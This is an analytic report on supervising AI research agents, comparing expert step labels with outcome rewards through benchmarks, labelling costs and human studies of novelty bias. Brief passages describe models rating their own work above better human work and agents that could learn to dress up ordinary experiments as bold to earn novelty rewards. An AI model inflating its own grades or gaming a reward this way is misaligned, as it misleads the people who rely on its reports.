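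TasteVal also leaves out some of the hardest parts of research. Its tasks are designed to be easy to verify, with low-noise scores that usually take under ten minutes to compute. The problem is given, so nobody has to decide what is worth studying. Progress came mostly from what Jaffe and Sherburn call shallow and moderate optimisation, such as tuning settings or adapting known methods. A language model reviewed 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components that were new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not require invention.

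The easy scoring seems to matter. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher doesn't know how its work will be scored and gets no validation score. On these versions, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks. No expert attempted these versions, so experts' performance might have dropped as much.

Models also do worse on research tasks that people have to grade. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Human graders gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered most. A TasteVal agent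 can tell when its first attempt is poor because it gets a new score after each experiment. An expert's label could provide such a signal to an agent writing a research plan for Epoch, which otherwise gets none.

An earlier round of the same tests includes an error that an expert would probably have caught. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, when it was a flaw in the set-up. Reading a few of the empty answers would have been enough to catch the mistake.

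Studies disagree on whether models are weaker at choosing questions or at designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Hong and colleagues found roughly the opposite, with models proposing promising research directions but weak plans for concrete experiments. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in the same fields later published, and likewise found that the proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. Part of that gap may come from the measure, since a good approach that nobody published would count as a miss.

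People are still well ahead of AI agents at finding new methods on at least one test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains after thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This doesn't show that experts could have labelled the right steps, because the people who discovered the technique had succeeded at one project, and other experts might have rejected the idea when they first heard it.

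### How often experts agree about proposals

A label is only useful if it reflects more than one person's preference. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much researchers agree about proposals in AI safety research. Baig and colleagues used a language model to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers judged each set of three, scoring every proposal from 1 to 5 and stating their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

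If there is a right answer, and two experts each find it with probability $p$ and make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}}{2}$$

This formula turns Baig and colleagues' agreement rates into rough estimates of accuracy.

| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Comparisons | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
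|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% | 62% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% | 50% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% | 71% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% | 80% |

Most of these judgements were close to chance accuracy. Even the 53% is within chance variation of 50%, and the true accuracy could be between 50% and about 70%. The theoretical example assumed that 15 independent experts were each right 70% of the time, which would make their majority right 95% of the time. If each were right 62% of the time, the majority would be right 84% of the time.

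Discussion alone didn't improve agreement. Judgements agreed clearly more often than chance only when researchers felt strongly about them after discussion, and agreement was higher still when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues used both filters to build a benchmark of 92 pairs, most of them comparing proposals for different questions, and estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. A developer could filter training labels in the same way, but researchers felt strongly about only 65 of the 353 comparisons they made after discussion, so the developer would discard 82% of the labels it paid for.

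Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Clearer proposals and better-matched experts would prevent many of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and experiments could settle some of those. A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which experiments can't resolve, so a developer who trains an agent on such labels has to decide whose priorities it should learn.

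These figures measure only agreement between experts, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Experts who share a mistaken belief would agree and still be wrong, so the formula would overstate their accuracy. Some of the researchers judged proposals outside their specialty, which may have lowered agreement. Choosing between whole projects may also be harder than choosing the next experiment in a project already under way.

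### How often annotators find the same mistake

Annotators of agents' records have a different task, because they know that the agent failed and have to find out where. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains records of failed attempts at tasks such as programming, travel planning and using websites, with an average length of 156 steps. In each record, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired.

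Two annotators working independently named the same step in 40.3% of pairs. They were within five steps in 50.3% of pairs, but more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. They agreed more often, in 66.1% of pairs, on which part of the system was responsible. Random guesses would almost never match on one step out of 156, so chance does not explain the annotators' agreement. Yet a developer who used only one annotator would often penalise a step that a second would have left alone. Zhang and colleagues had two experts settle the disagreements and dropped 60 of 1,200 records, including those that stayed ambiguous.

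Experts agree more when the question is narrower. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), language models flagged suspected errors in records of customer-service and data-analysis agents, and three professional data scientists judged whether each flag was right. On 15 records that all three reviewed, their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was also high in *AgentProcessBench*, where experts labelled every step. Many steps in such records are plainly fine, so agreeing on them is easier than agreeing on which mistake was decisive.

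Research decisions are in some ways easier to label than the failures in LongRCA Bench. A project has far fewer decisions than an agent's record has steps. The human projects that Gong and colleagues reconstructed had a median of 15 decisions. The expert only has to judge the decision at hand, without searching for the bad one, and can ignore everything that came later. Most experts also know the standard for some decisions, such as repeating an experiment when its result is within the noise.

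Judging a step before it is taken is harder in other ways. LongRCA Bench's annotators knew that the attempt had failed and could trace the error back from the wrong result. An expert judging in advance has to imagine what two experiments would show and what the agent would do with each result. Both options may also be defensible, in which case there is no error to find. Experts are therefore likely to agree most about checks and how to read results, and least about which direction to pursue. For judgements about direction, the TASTE figures are the better guide.

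### What a label costs

Measured annotation times vary mainly with how much the annotator has to read. In *Counsel*, reviewing the flagged steps took about 20 minutes per customer-service record and 30 minutes per data-analysis record. Pisupati and colleagues had annotators review flagged steps because finding the errors without help would have taken longer. They cite the TRAIL dataset, in which a person took about two hours to annotate one record of an agent fixing a software problem.

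*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) ranks six datasets of agent records by the cost of relabelling one record. TRAIL is the most expensive. The cheapest is the paper's own dataset, in which a program derives every label from known answers, and the second cheapest is one labelled with a language model's help.

Judging proposals takes a similar amount of time. In TASTE, each researcher spent about 18 minutes scoring a set of three proposals and 12 minutes discussing them. With four researchers and 45 sets, that comes to 90 hours of work, or about one hour for each of the 92 pairs in the final benchmark.

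The calculation below assumes that a project has 15 decisions, that an expert needs 20 minutes for each and that experts charge $200 an hour. This rate is higher than the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used to cost their experts' time. The labels for one project then cost:

$$15 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\text{ hour} \times \$200 = \$1{,}000$$

Each label costs about $67. Labelling the project would cost $595 at $119 an hour, or $3,000 with three experts per decision at the higher rate. Having an expert direct the whole project, as in TasteVal, costs about nine times as much as having an expert label an agent's decisions, and roughly as much as a new expert trajectory for a model to imitate.

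Labelling 500 projects would cost $500,000 and yield 7,500 labels, roughly as many as Qiu and colleagues used to train DataPRM. At the same price per label, gathering 800,000 labels, as many as Lightman and colleagues collected for mathematics, would cost $53 million. Keeping only the labels experts are strongly confident about raises the price of each one. If experts are strongly confident about 18% of decisions, as in TASTE, a project yields about three usable labels at more than $350 each.

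### Paying for results instead

A developer could instead spend the same money running both options. The table uses TasteVal's cost of $282 per project with Opus 5.5, which includes up to $100 for H100 time at $2.50 an hour and fees for all the AI models involved. The table also assumes two options at each of 15 evenly spaced decisions.

| What the developer pays for at every decision | Cost per project |
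|---|---|
| One expert's label | $1,000 |
| Running the rejected experiment too, and comparing the first results | $282 |
| Continuing the project once from the rejected option | $2,256 |
| Continuing the project 55 times from each option | $248,160 |

The second row doubles the number of experiments, so it costs about as much as another project. In the third row, the first decision needs a complete extra project, the second needs 14/15 of one, and so on, for a total of eight projects. The last row uses the number of replays needed to detect a rise in the chance of success from 25% to 50%.

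For small machine learning experiments, comparing first results is cheaper than asking an expert. The $67 spent on one label would buy 27 hours on an H100. But a first result shows only the immediate effect of a choice. In the blood-sample project, the shuffle check lowered the score when it led the agent to correct the leak, so an agent that compared first results would have learned to skip the check. The developer has to continue the project to see the check's benefit. A single continuation costs more than twice as much as a label, and its result depends mostly on luck.

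Training can pool evidence across projects, so its actual cost per decision is between the figures in the last two rows. Expert labels cost less than either figure, but they reflect any bias the experts share.

Expert labels become cheaper than first results when experiments are expensive. Suppose each experiment in a chemistry laboratory takes two weeks and costs $3,000. Running the rejected option at all 15 decisions would add $45,000, plus 30 weeks if the equipment can handle only one experiment at a time. Three experts could label all 15 decisions for $3,000 in total. The same is true of large AI experiments. One day on 1,000 H100s costs $60,000, as much as 900 labels. Expert labels are therefore most competitive where outcomes are slow or expensive, but experts in those areas have also seen fewer results to learn from.

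### What cheaper labels give up

*Annotrace*, a labelling tool by Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), uses a model judge to label a whole record in three to five seconds for a fraction of a cent. Two models agreed on 91% of the questions they were both asked, but there were only 22 such questions, and two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

Comparisons with people are less favourable. The best judge in *Counsel* located the error correctly in roughly 88% of its flags but gave the right reason in only 65%. A wrong reason does little harm if the developer uses only the score, but it matters if the agent gets the judge's comments as advice. The best automatic method in *LongRCA Bench* found the decisive step in 24.1% of records. On TASTE's 92 pairs of proposals, Fable 5 picked the one researchers preferred 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance.

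Models also have biases that training would pass on. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. When shown examples of expert preferences, they often learned crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes. A process reward model trained on a few experts' labels could do the same. In Hong's tests, models rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious flaw in a judge that grades agents built on the same model.

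A foresight judge also has to predict results, and models are improving at this. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment and the earlier scores in the same project, and asked them to predict the next score. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. No people made the same predictions, so it's unknown whether an expert would do better.

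Programs can supply cheap, correct labels if the developer builds the task from parts with known answers. Ma and colleagues did this with a kind of escape room, where agents solve small puzzles in mathematics and code and have to work out the right order. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 30.4% of the agents' mistakes happened in puzzles they still solved, including every mistake in choosing which puzzle to do next. An outcome reward for each puzzle would have missed these mistakes. However, real research rarely has a known right order, and labels from invented rules may not match anyone's judgement, as the small check of RD-Bench's labels suggested.

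Most of the saving may come from using experts selectively. If a model judge flags the four most doubtful decisions in each project and an expert labels only those, the cost falls from $1,000 to $267. However, the expert then sees only the decisions that the judge flags. Astra confidently treated its empty answers as a finding, and a judge that made the same mistake would not have flagged that step. *Counsel* has the same limitation. Its annotators reviewed only errors that a model had flagged, so the dataset can't show how many the models missed. A developer can estimate how many errors a judge misses by also sending the expert one randomly chosen unflagged decision per project, for another $67.

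## Whether judging steps holds research to established methods

If experts share a mistaken belief, an agent trained on their labels will learn it too. When the belief is that an unfamiliar method won't work, the agent may stop trying the method, and then nobody finds out that the experts were wrong. This is called lock-in, the tendency of feedback to favour methods its judges already accept. The argument that step labels cause lock-in has three premises:

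1. Experts tend to approve of methods they recognise.
2. Training makes approved choices more common and other choices rarer.
3. Some methods that turn out to be better look wrong at first.

If all three are true, an agent trained on step labels will miss some of the best methods, including ones it might have found without the labels. An outcome reward seems to avoid this problem, because a test score doesn't depend on whether anyone expected the method to work. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people, since no published study appears to have trained a research agent on experts' step labels.

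### How experts score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a real grant competition at a US medical school into an experiment. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals for work on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 evaluators received 15 randomly chosen proposals and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what other evaluators thought of them. The proposals contained ideas and hypotheses, so the evaluators were judging research before it had results.

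A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of published research. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if six of them are new, the share is about 9%. They then ranked the proposals by this share.

A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored lower. A straight line fitted to the whole range puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel, though a straight line can't show the initial rise.

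Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own publications, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists score lower because they notice more flaws. The first premise is therefore only partly right, since experts are hard on familiar topics but also mark down combinations of ideas that nobody has tried. The penalty for novelty didn't differ detectably between specialists and outsiders, so hiring judges from other fields, or more judges, probably wouldn't remove it.

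The study's main weakness is that the organisers could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. They controlled for the topic, the author's record and features such as length, but highly novel proposals may still be worse on average, in which case the low scores were fair. Nobody followed the projects to find out. Even if novel proposals are worse on average, a few could be exceptionally good, and one might expect evaluators to disagree more about them. Evaluators didn't disagree more, so they may be unable to see which novel ideas have unusual potential.

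Familiar choices also aren't always better. The chemists described earlier kept using the same few amines, although reactions with popular ingredients were no more likely to succeed.

### Good methods that looked wrong

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied how funding rules affect exploration in the life sciences. They begin with the biologist Mario Capecchi, who in 1980 asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. They thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence.

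The NIH funded the grant anyway, and Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project. It worked, and the review of his 1984 renewal began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007. The case shows that experts sometimes reject an excellent method. It doesn't show that they do so often, because people remember successes like Capecchi's and forget most of the rejected ideas that failed.

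Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, provide broader evidence from the citations of 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. Novel papers received more citations from other fields but not from their own. Their citations also came late, so they were less likely to be among the most cited papers when the researchers counted only the first few years. If citations reflect how much researchers value a paper, a novel paper's own field can be slow to appreciate it, and a developer would normally look for expert labellers in that field.

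The same data also point to a problem with outcome rewards. Early citations are an outcome, and rewarding them would penalise novel papers much as a sceptical reviewer does. Kargupta and colleagues rewarded their proposal agents partly for predicted citations, so their reward could have a similar bias. An outcome reward avoids lock-in only if the outcome doesn't depend on what people already accept.

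The board game Go has such an outcome. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate expert human moves and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from wins and losses. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. They also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

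This is a clear case of human examples holding a system back, but it is a weak guide to research. The rules of Go determine the winner without noise, winning is the real goal rather than a proxy for it, and a computer can simulate every game exactly. At the $282 that one TasteVal project cost with Claude Opus 5.5, 4.9 million projects would cost about $1.4 billion. The case also tests imitation of human play, rather than expert judgment of the system's own moves. An expert might have approved a strange move after studying it, even if no professional would have played it.

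### How training magnifies a small preference

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi_0(a)$ for how often the starting model chooses method $a$, $r(a)$ for the reward, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best under this training is:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose an agent uses an unfamiliar method in 20% of projects. Experts give that method an average score of 0.6 and the familiar one 0.7, a difference that a developer might not notice in the labels. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the trained agent uses the unfamiliar method in 3.3% of projects. If $\beta$ is 0.02, it does so in fewer than one project in 500.

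The second premise is therefore sound, but it applies to every reward, including a biased test score. Lock-in depends on whether anything can correct a mistaken reward. If the labels are the only reward, as in the strictest form of MONA, a method that experts wrongly reject stays rejected until they change their minds. If the developer adds the labels to an outcome reward as potential-based bonuses, the agent can still discover that the experts were wrong, provided it tries the method often enough.

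### Why tolerating early failure encourages exploration

An outcome reward can also discourage new methods, depending on when the outcome is measured. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) explains why with a model of a worker who chooses between two methods in each of two periods. The conventional method has a known chance of success $p_1$. The new method's chance is unknown, and its expected value $E[p_2]$ starts below $p_1$ but rises above it if the first attempt succeeds.

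A worker who explores tries the new method first, keeps it after a success, and goes back to the conventional method after a failure. This leads to more successes on average than using the conventional method twice if:

$$E[p_2] \;>\; \frac{p_1}{1 + E[p_2 \mid \text{success}] - p_1}$$

In a simple two-period example, a worker can use a conventional method that works half the time or try a new one that has a 40% chance of always working and otherwise never works. Using the conventional method twice gives 1.0 successes on average. Trying the new method first gives 0.4 in the first period and $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ in the second, or 1.1 in total. Although the new method is less likely to succeed in the first period, trying it first gives more successes overall because the worker learns which method to use in the second.

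Now suppose that exploring takes extra effort, which is worthwhile to the worker only if it earns at least 0.2 more. If the employer pays 1 for each success, exploring earns 0.1 more on average, so it isn't worth the effort. If the employer instead pays 1.5 for a success in the second period and nothing for one in the first, exploring earns 1.05 and the conventional method earns 0.75, a difference of 0.3, which is enough to justify the effort. Paying for early success favours the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed early.

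In Manso's full model, the worker can also do nothing, so the employer has to discourage laziness as well as excessive caution. The best contract for exploration pays nothing for a first-period success on its own, and it pays more for a failure followed by a success than for the reverse. When the new method is especially likely to fail at first, the contract may also pay for an early failure, because failure then suggests that the worker explored. The employer has to commit to the later payment in advance, because a series of short contracts can't reproduce these incentives.

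In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea with 379 people who ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager described a good strategy for selling in the business district. The best strategy was to sell near the school, but that required a different recipe and price, so a first attempt there would usually go badly.

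| Pay | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends if early profits are too low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

People paid on all their profits mostly fine-tuned the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored, but less systematically than those paid for later profits. Only 55% of the fixed-wage group kept careful records, compared with 82% of the group paid for later profits. Nobody judged the steps in this experiment, so outcome pay alone was enough to keep many people on an established method.

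### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, has rules close to those in Manso's model. It appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction freely, and gives them two years of reduced funding if it doesn't renew them. A typical NIH grant for a single project lasted three to five years and specified the work in advance. The NIH was also less forgiving of failure when it decided whether to renew a grant.

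Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on grants such as the NIH's. They dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They weighted the prize winners to resemble the investigators and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

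| Published papers | Estimated effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | +55% |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | +97% |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's weakest earlier work | +35% |

The last row comes from a simpler comparison after the appointments. Both hits and flops rose, as one would expect if the investigators took more risks. They also moved further from their earlier topics. Their output exceeded the comparison group's only after four or five years, so a review after three years would not have shown the benefit.

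The institute did not choose investigators at random, and its reviewers may have been good at spotting people who were about to explore anyway. Investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. They may have attracted better students too. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the funding rules, although more money and talent alone wouldn't obviously lead to more flops.

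The study doesn't compare rewarding process with rewarding outcomes, though it is sometimes an attractive argument for outcome rewards. NIH reviewers judged both the plan and the recent results. Hughes reviewers cared about results too, but later. Scientific output predicted who kept their position at the second review but not at the first, where reviewers mainly wanted to see that the scientist had started new projects with uncertain results. At the first review, then, they were judging process and rewarding risk. Manso's model also assumes that the employer can't see which method the worker chooses. A process supervisor can see it, and so could reward the attempt directly.

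### Forecasters who answered for process or accuracy

A forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency gives a more direct comparison. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The organisers trained them in good practice, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, and randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy or both.

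Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the training. The accuracy score was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. The scores below are for each group's average forecast.

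| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast after an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Neither | 0.41 | not reported |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.28 is roughly equivalent to giving a 63% probability to what happened, and 0.33 to giving it 59%. The group that was accountable for neither process nor outcomes is a poor comparison, because the organisers recruited it separately and didn't train it.

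One interpretation, which the results partly support, is that judging process spreads good practice that people already know, while judging outcomes helps people learn what nobody knows yet. Forecasters judged on process wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, the new forecasts were more accurate 85% of the time, regardless of which group had written the explanation. Individual forecasters judged on process and those judged on accuracy did about equally well on early questions, but those judged on accuracy did better on later ones, perhaps because they had learned something the training didn't cover.

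Other details fit this reading less well. People who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate in all three groups, so the known good practice did work. The process group may have fallen behind because it put effort into things that raised its process score, or because its feedback was less useful. It received process scores once a month, while the accuracy group received feedback on its accuracy about three times a month. The tournament also didn't compare a field where good practice is known with one where it isn't, which a proper test would require.

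Research agents rarely get feedback as good as these forecasters did. The tournament had 137 questions with clear answers within ten months, while a laboratory might finish a handful of projects in that time. The group judged on both process and accuracy is more relevant to training. It was nearly as accurate as the accuracy group and nearly as persuasive as the process group, so judging people on process did little harm when they were also judged on results.

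### Accepting a study before its results exist

Some journals offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. This removes the incentive to produce a positive result in order to get published.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. The format explains only part of the gap, since many Registered Reports repeated earlier studies and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. But researchers' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so judging papers by their results had probably hidden many negative findings.

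In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model* (2021), Soderberg, Errington and colleagues had 353 researchers rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable papers. Registered Reports scored 0.99 higher for methodological rigour, on a scale where differences could run from −4 to 4. They scored 0.13 higher for novelty, but the interval ran from −0.24 to 0.49, so there was no detectable difference.

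These ratings are evidence against lock-in, because reviewers had approved the methods in advance and the studies were rated no less novel. But the ratings may understate the problem, since researchers with unusual ideas might avoid a format where reviewers can object before the work begins. The raters were also experts, so they would have given a low score to any study that all experts undervalue. Finally, reviewers of a Registered Report only decide whether a study is good enough, and a small preference for the familiar would do the most harm when reviewers have to pick the best of several directions.

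### A score for matching later research

*IdeaTaste*, the November 2026 comparison of AI proposals with later human papers, measures something close to agreement with a research community. Six models wrote proposals using only literature from before 2026. A language model then checked whether papers published in 2026 had the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan, giving more weight to rarer matches. On this measure, the human papers matched one another only 11% to 14% of the time, depending on the field, and the AI proposals reached about 18% of that level.

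Eleven reviewers also rated 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched fewer and got 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. The number of human ideas a model matches is therefore a poor measure of the overall quality of its proposals.

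Reviewers rated the unmatched proposals' chance of success at 46.6, compared with 54.2 for proposals that matched a human paper. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched ideas are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That may well be true of most of them, but the ratings are circular as a test of lock-in to established methods, because they rely on experts to recognise ideas that experts might wrongly reject. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, compared with 39% of the papers, and this suspicion could have lowered their ratings. Running the experiments is the only way to find out whether the unmatched ideas are weaker.

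A developer who used the matching score as a reward would train the model to keep to established methods, because the score, like Gong and colleagues' similarity score, measures likeness rather than quality.

### Outcome rewards can narrow exploration too

An agent can only be rewarded for methods it tries, so an outcome reward is less open to new methods than the lock-in argument assumes when it compares that reward with expert labels. Suppose an agent uses a better method in 1% of its attempts, and training uses 16 attempts per task. The method appears at least once in only 15% of tasks. In the other 85%, training reinforces whichever familiar method did best, and the better one becomes rarer.

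In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models rewarded for correct answers solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. This suggests that training made the models more reliable at what they could already do, but less likely to use some of the rarer approaches that had also worked.

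Research ideas can narrow in the same way. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues had a model propose improvements to the training of language models, ran the ideas automatically and rewarded the measured results, without an expert judging any of the steps. The average result improved but the best one didn't, because the model converged on a few simple ideas.

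Other results from research agents are mixed. Outcome rewards alone made Qiu and colleagues' agent less varied, but training on measured progress made Samanta and colleagues' agent less likely to keep trying variants of an unproductive idea. Whether exploration narrows seems to depend at least as much on the details of training as on the source of the reward.

### Asking experts to reward informative risks

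Experts may reject a new method because the developer asks them the wrong question. In the example of the two methods, an expert who is asked which is more likely to succeed now will choose the conventional method, because its chance is 50% and the new method's is 40%. The same expert will choose the new method if asked which will lead to more successes in total, since the expected totals are 1.1 for the new method and 1.0 for the conventional one. Labels that record only whether a step will work are therefore biased against exploration, even when the expert's beliefs are accurate.

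The right question also makes some mistaken beliefs less harmful. If there are $T$ periods left, trying the new method once is worthwhile when its chance of being the kind that always works is above:

$$\frac{1}{T+1}$$

With two periods, the threshold is 33%, so an expert who thinks the chance is 30% when it is really 40% will wrongly reject the method. With ten periods, the threshold is 9%, and the same expert will approve it. But the lower threshold doesn't help when an expert's estimate is far too low. Capecchi's reviewers thought his chance of success was vanishingly small, so they would probably have rejected the project whichever question they were asked.

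The first Hughes review shows that a funder can ask experts to look for risk-taking, though the study didn't test that review separately from the rest of the programme. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching evaluators about their own limits and showing them a novelty score for each proposal, but they tested neither. In Qiu and colleagues' study, process reward models penalised useful errors, which suggests that automatic judges need similar guidance.

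Rewarding risk is dangerous too, because an agent that earns points for novelty can learn to propose strange experiments that teach it nothing, or to describe ordinary ones as bold. It would be safer to label experiments by whether the result would change what the agent does next. An unusual experiment is still uninformative if the agent's plan is the same whatever the result.

### Vetoing unsound steps without ranking sound ones

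Experts could also block only the steps that would make a result untrustworthy, and leave the choice among sound methods to the outcome reward. In the blood-sample project, an expert would veto using the validation patients' data to choose genes, but would not judge whether a neural network or a simple model was more promising. This uses expert judgement where it seems strongest, since experts agree more about checks and errors than about research directions.

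Pass/fail grading also avoids the magnified preference in the earlier example. If the scores of 0.7 and 0.6 are both above the bar, the familiar and unfamiliar methods get the same label, and training on that label doesn't favour either one. Registered Reports are the closest human precedent, since their reviewers mainly decide whether a design is good enough. Those studies were more rigorous without being noticeably less novel.

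A veto can still cause lock-in if experts mistake an unpromising method for an unsound one. Capecchi's reviewers thought his experiment would fail, not that it would give a misleading answer, and a strict veto would have ended it. The risk of a wrong veto also grows with the number of unfamiliar steps in a project. If experts block 10% of sound but unfamiliar steps, a project with three such steps has a 73% chance of getting through, while one with 15 has a 21% chance. The most original projects, which have the most unfamiliar steps, would therefore be blocked most often.

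Developers can reduce this risk by requiring the expert to name the specific error that would make the result invalid, such as leaked data or a missing control. The agent could then fix the error or show that it doesn't apply, and the expert's general feeling that the method won't work would not be enough to stop the agent. The agent could still waste money on sound experiments that fail, so developers would also need to set a budget limit and eventually reward the agent based on outcomes.
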